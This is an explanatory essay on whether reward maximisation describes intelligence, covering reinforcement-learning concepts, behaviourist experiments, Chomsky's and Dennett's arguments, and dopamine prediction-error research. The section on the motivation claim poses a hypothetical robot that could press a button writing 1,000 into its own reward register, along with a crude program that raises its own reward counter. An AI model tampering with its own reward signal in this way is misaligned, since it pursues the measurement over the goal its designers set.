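# Reward in theories of intelligence: whether maximising reward describes what intelligent systems do

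## What reward means and what is claimed for it

Many theories in psychology, neuroscience and artificial intelligence describe an intelligent system, such as a rat, a person or a chess program, as one that acts to get as much reward as it can. Psychologists took up the idea in the 1890s, with experiments on how animals learn to escape from boxes. Neuroscientists later looked for signs of reward in the firing of brain cells. Computer scientists built a branch of artificial intelligence on it, called reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Some of them have gone further and proposed that intelligence amounts to maximising reward.

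Whether maximising reward describes what intelligent systems do depends a good deal on what "reward" means, and people switch between several meanings of the word. It also depends on the specific claim being made, because two people who both think that intelligence is "about reward" may disagree on nearly everything else.

### A robot at a junction

Reinforcement learning has the most exact vocabulary for discussing reward. For example, if a robot collects empty cans in an office building, its control program is the agent, the system that receives observations and chooses actions. Everything outside the agent is its environment, which by convention includes the robot's own wheels, camera and battery, since the program cannot change them at will.

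The agent receives an observation (a camera picture), takes an action (turn left), receives another observation, and so on. Its history is the sequence of observations and actions so far. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action, given what it has observed so far. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) uses a formal version in which a policy takes in the history and the newest observation and gives a probability for each possible action. The history matters because a robot that has already emptied the room on the left may do better to turn right the next time, though the camera shows the same junction.

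At each step the agent also receives a reward, a single number. Suppose a can lies one step to the left of the junction, and picking it up brings a reward of 2. To the right, a corridor leads to the canteen, where picking up a full crate on the fourth step brings a reward of 10. The first three steps along the corridor bring no reward, and the run ends when the robot picks something up.

The total of the rewards over time is the return. Usually later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 that multiplies in once for each step of delay:

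G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Turning left gives a return of 2 whatever γ is. With γ = 0.9, turning right gives 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, so the robot should go to the canteen. With γ = 0.5, turning right gives 0.5³ × 10 = 1.25, so it should take the nearby can. The best choice changes at about γ = 0.585, where γ³ is 0.2. The building and the rewards are the same in both cases, so knowing that an agent maximises reward is not enough to determine its behaviour without also knowing how much it discounts future rewards.

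Discounting also makes it possible to compare endless rewards by their totals. Without it, an agent that receives 1 at every step forever has an infinite total, and so does one that receives 2. With discounting, a constant reward of 1 adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9.

Value is the return that an agent can expect from a given situation onwards. With γ = 0.9 and a robot that keeps going, the spot one step short of the crate has a value of 10, the spot before that 9, then 8.1, and the junction 7.29. Each figure is the reward on the next step plus γ times the value of the next spot. The corridor brings no reward, but value rises along it, so an agent that has learned these values can head towards a distant reward by comparing one spot with the next. Value averages over possible outcomes, so if the canteen is locked on half of all days, and a locked door ends the run with nothing, the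 right turn is worth half of 7.29, or 3.645, which is still more than the can is worth.

In the usual formulation, the environment sends the agent its reward. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead describes an agent that computes its own rewards by comparing its internal state with its internal goal. Returns are calculated the same way in both cases, but whether a designer supplies the reward or the agent computes it may affect whose goal we take it to be.

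### Five things called reward

Outside the equations, the word "reward" covers much more. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* defines rewards as objects or events that make an animal approach and consume them, teach it to do so, count as good outcomes of economic decisions, and evoke pleasant feelings. This definition works when all four effects occur together, as when a hungry rat gets a food pellet, but they do not always do so. *Distinct cholinergic circuits underlie discrete effects of reward on attention* attributes some historical confusion to how common the word is, and treats pleasure, reinforcement and motivation as separable. For theories of intelligence, there are five things to distinguish.

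In one sense, reward is the signal received, which in the robot example is the number 10, not the crate. If a faulty sensor reported a crate in an empty canteen, the robot would still receive the 10.

The arithmetic above does not require any feeling, including pleasure. Even in creatures that feel pleasure, it can be separate from motivation. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* describes a division that the psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson proposed around 1990 between "wanting" (the pull that a reward exerts), "liking" (the pleasure it gives) and "learning" (the associations and predictions that past experience leaves behind). Addiction shows why the division might be useful. Repeated drug use can make the brain's dopamine system more sensitive. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* points out that if dopamine also produced the pleasure of drugs, as an older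 theory held, addicts should enjoy their drugs more and need less of them, which nobody thinks is what happens. Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, explains the division in terms of reinforcement learning, proposing that liking supplies quick, provisional information about what a good is worth in the long run, which later experience can cancel. On this proposal, pleasure is closer to an initial estimate of value than to reward.

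Reward can also mean an event that strengthens a habit, however it feels. Psychologists call this a reinforcer. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* similarly defines a reward as anything an animal will work for. But an agent can work for something without learning from it. In most reinforcement learning algorithms, the agent learns from the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward and value it gets and what it had predicted. A robot that fully predicts the crate and then gets it learns nothing new, though the reward is still 10 and the trip was still worth making.

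A ranking of outcomes differs from a reward signal because it doesn't require anyone to receive anything. Economists and decision theorists write such a ranking as a utility function, which gives better outcomes higher numbers. The owner of the building can prefer clean offices to dirty ones even on a day when no person or sensor is there to notice, but a signal that depends on sensors will miss the difference. Bowling and colleagues start from rankings of whole histories, and treat the agent's own ranking separately from the designer's.

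Finally, people use "reward" to mean a goal, the state of affairs that an agent is trying to bring about. A goal can be stated without numbers, as in "get the crate out of the canteen before noon". It can also differ from whatever sets off a reward signal. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, a philosophical account, identifies desires with a state of the brain's reward system. But a cue that reliably precedes food often comes to cause reward signals in place of the food. The account treats such a cue as an indicator of a desire, so on this account a dog whose reward system responds to the dinner bell wants dinner rather than the bell.

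### Describing, training and wanting

The sentence "the agent maximises reward" has three readings even after everyone has agreed that reward is a number.

The claim that a system maximises reward may be a description of its behaviour. An ecologist watches a gull drop mussels on rocks and finds that it behaves as if it were maximising energy per minute. That description can predict the gull's behaviour well even if nothing in its brain adds up energy. The weakness of this reading is that it fits any system. If a system scores 1 whenever it does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise, it maximises reward perfectly. Even a stone maximises a reward for lying still. The description is useful only when the reward is simpler than the behaviour, or when it predicts behaviour that nobody has seen yet. Bowling and colleagues make a related complaint about defining goals by behaviour. They argue that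 if the goal is simply a certain policy, intelligence has little left to compute beyond carrying the policy out.

The claim that a system maximises reward may be a statement about training. During training, a learning rule uses the reward to adjust the policy so that actions that led to high returns become more likely. If the engineers then disconnect the reward channel and stop the learning, the robot will go on collecting cans, because past rewards have already shaped its policy.

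The claim that an agent maximises reward may also be about what the agent represents and wants. On this reading, the agent estimates the reward each action would bring and uses that estimate to choose actions, with reward as its goal. This differs from saying that reward shaped the agent during training. Suppose a robot trained to collect cans now has a button that writes 1,000 into its reward register, and it understands what the button does. A robot that wants reward would press the button, while one that wants cans would drive past, even though the two might have behaved identically for years before the button appeared.

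### McCarthy's definition and the question of goals

Reinforcement learning researchers often quote a definition of intelligence from John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world." The word "computational" presumably excludes other things that help in achieving goals, such as physical strength and money. Under this definition, people, many animals and some machines have intelligence to different degrees. McCarthy did not think the definition settled much. He answered "Not yet" to the question of whether there was a solid definition that did not depend on human intelligence, because no one could characterise in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent.

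The definition also relies on the word "goals" without explaining what a goal is. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, adopts the definition but recognises this gap. Matuschak, in *Rich Sutton*, summarises a 2016 note in which Sutton asks whether a thermostat is trying to achieve a goal. Drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Sutton answers that a system has a goal when treating it as having one is a useful way to understand it, so having a goal depends partly on the observer. For example, a guest who only turns the dial may find it useful to think that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees, while a repairer who can see the switch and the wiring has no use for that idea.

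This relaxed view of goals fits a little awkwardly with what Sutton has said since. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton calls goals the essence of intelligence and says that a system without them is "just a behaving system". If whether a system has a goal depends on the observer, then whether it is intelligent seems to depend on the observer too. Sutton might accept that, but many people who use the definition would not.

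Reward offers a firmer answer by defining a goal as whatever the reward scores, which can be anything. In the same interview, Sutton suggests winning for a chess player, something related to nuts for a squirrel, and avoiding pain and getting pleasure for animals in general. Bowling and colleagues argue that if every goal can be written as a reward, which is Sutton's "reward hypothesis", and if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, then a full solution to reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

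### Four claims

The expressiveness claim is that every goal can be written as maximising a reward. It is about which goals a stream of numbers can represent, so it could be true even if no agent had ever learned anything.

David Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities called intelligence. According to this sufficiency claim, perception, language and planning would all appear because they help a system get reward.

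The necessity claim is that nothing can be intelligent without an internal reward or an equivalent standard. On this view, without such a standard no action is better or worse than another, so there is nothing for a system to be good at.

The motivation claim is that a system trained by reward comes to pursue reward itself. This is a prediction about what training produces inside the system, and a case like the robot with the button would test it.

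These four claims are distinct, though they are easy to mistake for one. In a discussion published by the website AIhub, another speaker suggested to Sutton that an agent attempting to maximise reward in a general setting will become generally intelligent, and Sutton agreed that this was "not unfair". This is the sufficiency claim. Someone can accept it without accepting the other three, and simple cases show how the claims differ.

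A heating system could have a reward at each moment equal to minus the gap between the room's temperature and 20 degrees. The reward captures the goal exactly, so expressiveness holds for this goal. But a simple switch can earn nearly all of the reward without any intelligence. The sufficiency claim therefore has to include a rich environment, which would account for a good part of the resulting intelligence. McGill University lecture slides on Silver and colleagues' *Reward is Enough* give "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a possibly better title.

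Suppose the owner of the can-collecting robot will not accept any risk of injury, however small, for any number of cans. No reward can represent that ranking. If each can earns 1 point and an injury loses a million, a one-in-two-million risk of injury lowers the expected reward by only half a point, so one extra can outweighs it. With a larger penalty, an extra can still outweighs a small enough risk. The expressiveness claim therefore fails in this case. The robot might still become extremely capable by maximising the imperfect reward, and the sufficiency claim would then still hold.

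Reward could be sufficient for intelligence without being necessary, just as matches can light a fire but so can lightning. McCarthy describes a tradition of "logical AI" in which a program holds its goals as sentences in a formal language and infers which actions are appropriate. This design doesn't require a reward signal. If such a program became intelligent, it would be a counterexample to the claim that intelligence needs reward in the strict sense, though a defender could reply that the goal sentences are themselves an "equivalent standard". Bowling and colleagues suggest that a weaker form of necessity may hold, in which a system able to achieve every kind of goal would have to maximise expected reward at least implicitly, whatever its makers had built into it. That claim is harder to refute but less informative about what happens inside the system. A worm that moves towards food and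 away from poison has some standard of better and worse but will never do algebra, so such a standard may be necessary for intelligence but is far from sufficient.

The motivation claim is likewise independent of the others. Training by reward might produce a highly intelligent robot that cares about cans and ignores the button. Reward would then have been sufficient for intelligence, even though the robot does not pursue reward. Conversely, a crude program might learn that one of its two available actions raises its own reward counter, choose that action for the sake of the counter, and have no other abilities. It would pursue only reward, but it would not be intelligent.

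## Reinforcement as a theory of behaviour, 1898 to 1975

Reward first became a general theory of behaviour through experiments on cats. In 1898 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike published studies in which hungry cats had to escape from wooden boxes to reach food. In one of the easier boxes, the door opened when the cat clawed at a loop. A cat would squeeze, bite and claw at everything until it hit the loop by accident, and Thorndike timed each escape. Cat 12 took 160 seconds on its first trial, then 30, 90, 60 and 15. In the last four of its 24 trials, it took between 6 and 8 seconds.

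The times fell gradually and unevenly, which Thorndike took to mean that the cat had not worked out how the door opened. He opened another box himself whenever the cat inside licked itself, so there was no mechanism to work out. Cats learned this too, and over time the lick shrank to a quick turn of the head and a flick or two of the tongue. Cats often failed to escape from more complicated boxes. Five of the eight cats that tried a box with a thumb latch never learned to open it, presumably because they rarely made the right movement by accident.

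Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, summed up such results in the law of effect. If satisfaction accompanies or closely follows an animal's response to a situation, the connection between the situation and the response grows stronger, so the response becomes more likely when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection, and greater satisfaction or discomfort changes it more. Thorndike defined a satisfying state as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or preserve. An observer can therefore check whether food satisfies a cat by watching whether the cat goes to the food and stays there, before finding out whether food strengthens any of the cat's responses.

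Thorndike's law of effect describes how training changes behaviour. It doesn't require the cat to have reward as its goal, or guarantee that the cat gets as much reward as it can. Thorndike noted that a slightly satisfying response made often may win out over a more satisfying one made rarely, and that delay weakens the effect. He thought a cat that had to wait 500 seconds for the door to open would almost certainly never form the habit. An animal that learns this way could settle for a poor but immediate reward and never discover a much better one.

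Thorndike nevertheless thought that this law, together with a law that repetition strengthens habits, explained all learning. He thought that even learning to speak did not require a separate ability to imitate. On his account, a baby babbles, adults reward the sounds that resemble words, and the baby learns to use those sounds to get results.

### Skinner's box

B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviourist of the next generation, replaced the puzzle box with a box containing a bar. When a rat presses the bar, a food pellet drops into a tray, and the rat presses more often. Skinner called the pellet a reinforcer and the bar press an operant, meaning a response that no obvious stimulus sets off. If pellets arrive only while a light is on, the rat comes to press only then. An experimenter can train a rat or pigeon to do complicated things by rewarding closer and closer approximations to them.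 On this theory, money and approval become reinforcers through their association with food and other basic reinforcers.

Skinner defined reinforcers purely by their strengthening effect, without reference to satisfaction, and found out by experiment which stimuli had that effect. Clark Hull, who led a rival behaviourist school at Yale, instead tied reinforcement to the reduction of a drive such as hunger. According to *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, Hull aimed to calculate the exact probability of each response on each trial. He assumed that principles learned from simple mazes would later explain behaviour in general.

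In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner applied his principles to language. The linguist Noam Chomsky, in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959), summarised the book as claiming that present stimuli and past reinforcement overwhelmingly determine what a speaker says, and that the speaker's own contribution is trivial. On Skinner's account, a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to subtle properties of the painting, much as a rat responds to a light. Skinner believed that laboratory methods would extend to people "without serious modification".

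### What the rats knew before the food came

By then some experiments had already produced results that the theory had difficulty explaining. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze of fourteen T-shaped junctions, once a day for 17 days, and counted their wrong turns. Some rats found food at the end every day, some never did, and the rest found it only from day 11 onwards.

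The errors of the late-fed rats fell sharply on day 12, after a single run that ended in food. If reward builds the habit of turning the right way, these rats should have learned little without food and then improved step by step once it appeared, as the always-fed rats had done from the start. According to Macmillan's textbook chart *Latent Learning*, they then seemed to make even fewer errors than the always-fed rats. The never-fed rats improved only a little. According to Ormrod (2008), Tolman concluded that an animal can learn without its behaviour changing, and called this latent learning. The late-fed rats had learned the maze during the first ten days but had no reason to hurry through it.

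Defenders of reinforcement replied by pointing to the small improvement in the never-fed rats. *Tell me why* attributes this improvement to the small reward of getting out of the maze. If so, the late-fed rats had been receiving small rewards all along. Hull later added an incentive term to his equations, so that a larger reward could immediately improve an animal's performance of an existing habit. Together these two ideas can account for the jump on day 12, but accepting them means giving up the simple view that performance shows how strongly reward has built a habit.

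Hugh Blodgett reported latent learning in 1929, but two attempts to reproduce his result in the 1940s failed, perhaps because the experimenters used dry food instead of wet mash. In the late 1950s, Chomsky quoted a standard survey of learning theory that described latent learning as beyond doubt under the right conditions. Whether rats can learn without any reinforcement is a harder question. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and criticised the common assertion that latent learning experiments settled it.

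Tolman later made the stronger claim that rats form a "cognitive map" of their surroundings. To test it, Tolman and colleagues trained 56 rats in the 1940s to follow a winding route to food, then blocked the route to see whether the rats would choose a more direct path they had never used. The researchers reported that many did. But a lamp behind the food was the only light in the room, so a rat could have chosen the direct path by heading for the lamp. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis of later versions of the experiment, found that the result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence of shortcutting. This weakens the case for maps, but the rats in the 1930 experiment had still learned something about the maze before any food appeared in it.

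### Two cues and one shock

Wilfred Brogden tested learning without reward more directly in 1939. He used the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov's method, in which an animal learns to respond to a cue, such as a bell, that regularly comes before food or pain. Brogden presented a light and a bell together to dogs 200 times, with nothing afterwards. He then paired one of the two with an electric shock to the paw until each dog lifted its paw at that cue alone. Finally, he presented the other cue by itself.

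The dogs often lifted their paws at that cue, while control dogs that had not experienced the light and bell together hardly ever did. This effect is now called sensory preconditioning. A pure reinforcement account predicts that the dogs would do nothing, because that cue had never come before a shock and they had gained or avoided nothing by noticing that the light and bell went together. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, count Brogden's work among the findings that showed animals forming associations between events that are not reinforcing.

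A small hidden reward is a less plausible explanation here than in the maze. Dogs may find lights and bells mildly interesting, and that interest could reward them for paying attention, but it wouldn't explain why a dog links this particular light to this particular bell. The dog seems to have stored a fact about its environment, which became useful only when one of the two cues came to signal a shock.

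In the late 1960s Leon Kamin found the opposite problem, in which the reinforcer was present but the animal failed to learn. Kamin's rats pressed a lever for food. They stopped pressing when a cue made them fear a shock, which gave a measure of how much they had learned about the cue. Kamin first paired a noise with a shock 16 times. He then presented the noise and a light together, followed by the shock, for eight trials. Other rats had only the eight trials with both cues.

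If a cue gains strength whenever a reinforcer closely follows it, both groups should fear the light about equally. Kamin scored fear by dividing the presses during the light by the total during the light and an equal period just before it. A score of 0 means the rat stopped pressing, and 0.5 means it pressed at its usual rate. The rats that had only the eight trials with both cues scored about 0.05. Those that already knew about the noise scored about 0.45, so they had learned almost nothing about the light.

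Kamin called this blocking. Because the noise already predicted the shock, the rats didn't learn to associate the light with it. As Dudhabhate and Costa point out, learning returns if the experimenter changes the reinforcer, for example by making it larger or smaller. These findings led to learning rules based on surprise, most famously the Rescorla-Wagner rule of 1972. Blocking shows that following a cue closely with a reinforcer isn't enough for learning, because the reinforcer's effect depends on what the animal already expects, but it isn't evidence that animals can learn without reinforcement.

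### An electrode in place of food

While these results made reinforcement look more complicated, James Olds and Peter Milner seemed to have found it in the brain. At McGill University, Olds noticed that a rat with an electrode in its brain kept returning to the part of a table where it had received a pulse of current. He and Milner then let rats deliver the current to themselves by pressing a lever, and published the results in 1954. Rats with electrodes in certain places, especially the septal area near the front of the brain, pressed again and again. One pressed more than 7,500 times in 12 hours, and practically stopped when the experimenters switched off the current.

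This was awkward for Hull's theory, because the current did not feed the rat or meet any other obvious bodily need. Chomsky's review mentions that Olds drew this conclusion. The result fit Skinner's definition, since the current strengthened lever-pressing and was therefore a reinforcer. The experiment also suggested a possible answer to the worry that "reinforcement" was only a label for whatever strengthens behaviour. If reward had a location in the brain, a scientist might identify it by looking there instead of waiting to see what the animal learned.

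The finding was less conclusive than it looked. Current from an electrode spreads to many cells and to fibres that only pass through the area, so an effective site isn't necessarily where the brain computes reward. An animal that presses frantically may also want the stimulation without liking it.

### False or empty

Chomsky objected to how Skinner used the word "reinforcement". Skinner's law of conditioning says that an operant becomes stronger if a reinforcing stimulus follows it. But a reinforcing stimulus is defined as one that strengthens operants, so the law is true by definition. Chomsky did not mind this in the laboratory, where "reinforcer" means a pellet and the experimenter wants to know how the timing of pellets affects lever pressing. He did object to Skinner's claim that people learn to speak through reinforcement, because it sounds like a discovery but relies on the same circular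 definition.

Chomsky thinks the claim that learning requires reinforcement is false if reinforcement means something an observer can identify independently of the learning. Immigrants' children pick up a language in the street from other children, often better than their highly motivated parents do, and children learn words from television without anyone carefully rewarding them. Animals also learn without obvious rewards. Monkeys will learn to tell objects apart just to look out of a window for 30 seconds, and will solve mechanical puzzles simply left in their cage. A theorist can posit a drive to explore or manipulate things, but the drive doesn't explain the monkey's learning if that learning is the only evidence for it.

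Skinner uses "reinforcement" much more loosely in his own examples. A child who imitates an aeroplane reinforces himself automatically. A writer is reinforced by readers who will live centuries later, and a musician plays what he finds it reinforcing to hear. The reinforcer may arrive after the person is dead, or exist only in the imagination. Chomsky concludes that "X is reinforced by Y" has become another way of saying that X wants or likes Y. The theory is then hard to refute, but saying that a musician is reinforced by what he hears adds nothing to saying that he likes it.

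The word "stimulus" has the same problem. Someone looking at a painting might say "Dutch", but might equally say that it clashes with the wallpaper or hangs too low. Skinner can always name a property of the painting that controlled the remark, but only after hearing it. Later theories of reward have drawn similar complaints, and *Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) treats the sufficiency claim as a new form of radical behaviourism.

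The behaviourists had a partial answer to the charge of circularity before Chomsky made it. In 1950 the psychologist Paul Meehl pointed out that a reinforcer discovered in one situation should work in others. If food pellets strengthen bar-pressing, we can predict that they will also strengthen pulling a chain, and the prediction could fail. David Premack later offered a way to predict reinforcers without having seen them work, by measuring what an animal does when it is free to choose. In his experiments, thirsty rats would run in order to drink, while rats deprived of exercise would drink in order to run. Premack's work made reinforcers easier to predict, but it also meant that nothing is a reinforcer in every situation.

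Kenneth MacCorquodale replied to the review in 1970. He defended Skinner's book as a hypothesis about which known principles might explain speech, and complained that much of Chomsky's evidence counted against drive-reduction theory, which Skinner did not hold. Chomsky had acknowledged that Skinner rejected it. There is also some dispute about what Skinner believed. Chomsky reads him as making reinforcement necessary for learning a language, while Jensen lists the claim that he thought it necessary for learning in general as a textbook error.

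These replies successfully defend the law of effect for rats, but they do much less to support the theory of language. To answer Chomsky on language, someone would have had to specify in advance what reinforces a child's sentences and then show that the child learned those sentences and not others. MacCorquodale more or less conceded that nobody had done so when he defended the book as only a hypothesis.

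### Dennett moves selection inside

Daniel Dennett agreed that Skinner's theory had failed, but thought the behaviourists had an important insight. His 1975 paper *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away* begins from the requirement that any explanation of intelligence must not take intelligence for granted. If a person chooses well because a clever part of the mind tells them what to choose, we still have to explain what makes that part clever.

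Darwin's theory of natural selection meets this requirement. Organisms vary, the environment eliminates the less successful ones, and the result looks intelligently designed although there was no designer. The law of effect works the same way on behaviour. A cat tries many movements, and the consequences preserve the one that opens the door, without the cat having to understand anything. Dennett suspected that only a process of this kind could explain intelligence without presupposing it.

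On this view, Skinner's mistake was to let selection act only on behaviour that had already taken place. People often do something sensible the first time they face a problem. Someone moving a sofa may imagine it on its side and on its end before lifting it, then carry it through the door at the first attempt. No past reward for that exact movement explains the success. Dennett proposed that the brain contains an "inner environment" in which one process generates possible actions and another tests them before the body carries one out. The person can then reject bad ideas without acting on them, which is faster and safer than trying them all.

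Dennett found a working model in artificial intelligence, where many programs of the time generated possible solutions to a problem and tested each against a criterion. A programmer could break both steps into operations too simple to need any intelligence. In people, the criteria would come from evolution or from earlier learning, which had itself come from selection. The model is also consistent with Tolman's results, because a rat that has learned the layout of a maze could use what it knows to reject a wrong turn before taking it.

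Dennett's argument gives some support to the necessity claim, though the standard it requires could be a pass-or-fail test of an idea. It is also unclear how much of the sorting has to happen within one lifetime. Chomsky cites imprinting, in which young birds, without any reward, become attached to whatever suitable object they see at a certain age. Dennett can reply that evolution selected the birds' disposition to do this, but that makes the law of effect a claim about the history of the species as well as about individual learning.

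Chomsky's objection can also apply to inner selecting criteria. If any inner preference counts as one, we can credit one to every animal that learns anything. We can look for the criterion in a computer program's code, but for an animal we need evidence of it apart from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Without that evidence, we have said no more than Skinner did about the musician.

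## Prediction errors and dopamine, 1972 to 2026

In the 1990s neuroscientists found what looked like independent evidence for an inner criterion of this sort. The firing of certain brain cells closely matched a term in an equation for learning from reward, and researchers could record it directly instead of inferring it from what the animal learned. The equation had come from psychology by way of computer science, and started as an explanation of blocking, in which an animal learns little about a new cue when another cue already predicts the outcome.

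### Surprise as a formula

In 1972 the American psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that every cue has an associative strength, V, which changes after each trial by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

The symbol λ (lambda) stands for the greatest strength the reinforcer can support, and ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present. The difference between them is the prediction error. The speed of learning depends on α (alpha), which is larger for more noticeable cues, and β (beta), which varies with the reinforcer.

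Suppose the maximum strength λ is 1 and the learning rate αβ is 0.5. A light followed by food starts with a strength of 0, which rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 over three trials. The steps get smaller because the food is less of a surprise each time. Now suppose a noise has already reached a strength of 1, and the experimenter presents it together with a new light before the food. The error is 1 − (1 + 0), or 0, so the light gains no strength, an effect called blocking.

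The rule also predicts that cues can lose strength even when food still follows them. If an experimenter trains a noise and a light separately until each has a strength of 1, and then presents them together with the usual food, the combined prediction is 2 and the error is −1, so both cues should weaken. Experiments have confirmed this effect, which psychologists call overexpectation. A theory in which food simply strengthens its connection with whatever came before it would predict that both cues get stronger.

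Dudhabhate and Costa point out that the rule treats a trial as a single event, so it cannot represent when the food arrives. They add that it does not explain why an animal is slow to learn about a cue it has often met before without consequences.

### Learning before the food arrives

Richard Sutton and his colleague Andrew Barto dealt with the problem of time in the 1980s. Their algorithm, temporal-difference learning, gives each moment its own value, which is the return expected from then on. As the learner passes from one moment to the next, it computes an error, δ (delta):

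δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

The reward just received plus the discounted value of the new situation is a better-informed estimate of V(now) than the old one, because part of it is observed rather than predicted. The learner therefore moves V(now) a fraction of the way towards this new estimate. It doesn't have to wait for the end of the trial, or remember all its earlier actions to work out which moment led to the outcome.

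For example, suppose a light comes on and, after a pause, food arrives with a reward of 1. Every value starts at 0, the learner corrects each value by half the error, and γ is 1 for simplicity. The light comes on at random moments, so we can treat the value just before it as 0 throughout.

On the first trial, only the food is a surprise. Its error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, which raises the value of the pause to 0.5. On the second trial, the start of the pause also produces a positive error, 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, which raises the value of the light to 0.25. The food's error is now 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the value of the pause rises to 0.75. On the third trial, the light produces an error for the first time.

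| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the pause begins | Error when the food arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

The errors in each row add up to 1, and they move towards the earliest event that predicts the food. After many trials, the error is 1 at the light and 0 at the food. If the food then fails to arrive, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 1, or −1.

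The algorithm also worked on much harder problems. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, used it to train a program that played backgammon at about the level of the best human players.

### Dopamine neurons in monkeys

Dopamine is a chemical that some nerve cells use to signal to others. Many of the cells that release it sit in the midbrain and send fibres to the frontal cortex and the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. Scientists had several reasons to connect dopamine with reward. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong its effects, and *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* recounts that blocking dopamine disrupts the electrical self-stimulation that Olds and Milner discovered.

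The neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz spent years recording single dopamine neurons in monkeys. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared those recordings with the temporal-difference error. In one task, a monkey learned to touch a lever for a drop of juice when a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell below its resting rate when the juice should have come, more than a second after the light.

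These three results match the first trial, the fully trained state and the missing food in the worked example. The dip is especially persuasive, because nothing happens at that moment for the neurons to respond to. Juice that came half a second early or late also set off a burst, so the neurons' activity depended on when the reward was due as well as whether it came.

Only 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons responded this way. The neurons also fired for a while at new stimuli unrelated to reward.

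Schultz and colleagues thought the dopamine signal could guide action as well as improve predictions. An animal could keep doing the same thing while the prediction error is positive and try something at random when it isn't. This simple rule accounts for how bees forage on flowers that yield varying amounts of nectar.

They also saw a problem with a signal that is only a single number. The neurons responded the same way to a piece of apple and a drop of juice, so an animal that learned from this signal alone might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. They concluded that other parts of the brain must keep track of what the reward is.

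Some later evidence suggests that the single scale is real. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* compares two gambles that both average 0.65 ml of juice, one offering 0.5 or 0.8 ml and the other 0.1 or 1.2 ml. When the researchers fed the recorded dopamine responses into a temporal-difference model, the model gave the wider gamble a higher value, consistent with the preferences implied by the animals' choices. The dopamine responses therefore seem to reflect what a reward is worth to the animal rather than its volume.

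### Switching the signal on

Recordings could not establish that the dopamine signal causes learning. In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tested whether it does, using optogenetics. This technique makes chosen neurons sensitive to light, so that an optical fibre in the brain can switch them on for about a second.

Rats first learned that a sound meant sugar water at a port. The researchers then added a flashing lamp. Since the sound already predicted the sugar, the rats should have learned little about the lamp. But in some rats, the researchers used light to activate dopamine neurons each time the sugar arrived, which imitated a positive prediction error. When the lamp flashed alone the next day, these rats spent more time at the port than rats that had received the stimulation between trials or rats that had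 no light-sensitive neurons.

The difference was clear on the first of the three test trials, but averaged over all three it fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). A second set of experiments gave stronger results. The researchers replaced the sugar with plain water, or with nothing, and activated the neurons when the sugar was due. The rats kept visiting the port for longer than the comparison groups, and some of the difference remained a day later without any stimulation.

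Steinberg and colleagues also tested whether the stimulation made the sugar more rewarding. They paired the stimulation with one of two flavoured drinks that the rats liked equally, and the rats did not come to prefer that flavour. This suggests that the stimulation acted as a prediction error and not as extra sweetness. It was still rewarding in one sense, since the rats would poke their noses into a hole to obtain it.

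If the prediction error moves to the cue, it should be able to cause learning there too. *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* describes a test by Maes and colleagues in which rats learned first that a tone predicted food, then that a light predicted the tone. The researchers silenced dopamine neurons in some rats between the light and the tone, and those rats later responded less to the light. This supports the theory, but it doesn't settle whether the light normally gains value of its own or just a link to the tone.

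### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, who proposed the division between wanting and liking, judged liking from rats' faces. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. In experiments published in 1989 and 1998, they and their colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the striatum of rats. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, yet they still licked their lips as before when sugar water reached their tongues. In a later study, mice with unusually high dopamine ran to sweet food faster but did not seem to enjoy it more.

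On this view, dopamine gives a reward its pull, which Berridge and Robinson call incentive salience, while other chemicals, such as the brain's own opioids, contribute more to pleasure. They also thought that dopamine was unnecessary for learning, partly because the rats without it could still learn to dislike a sweet taste that illness had followed. This last argument is less convincing, because learning to avoid a poison may use different machinery from learning to find food, and Steinberg's rats did learn from dopamine.

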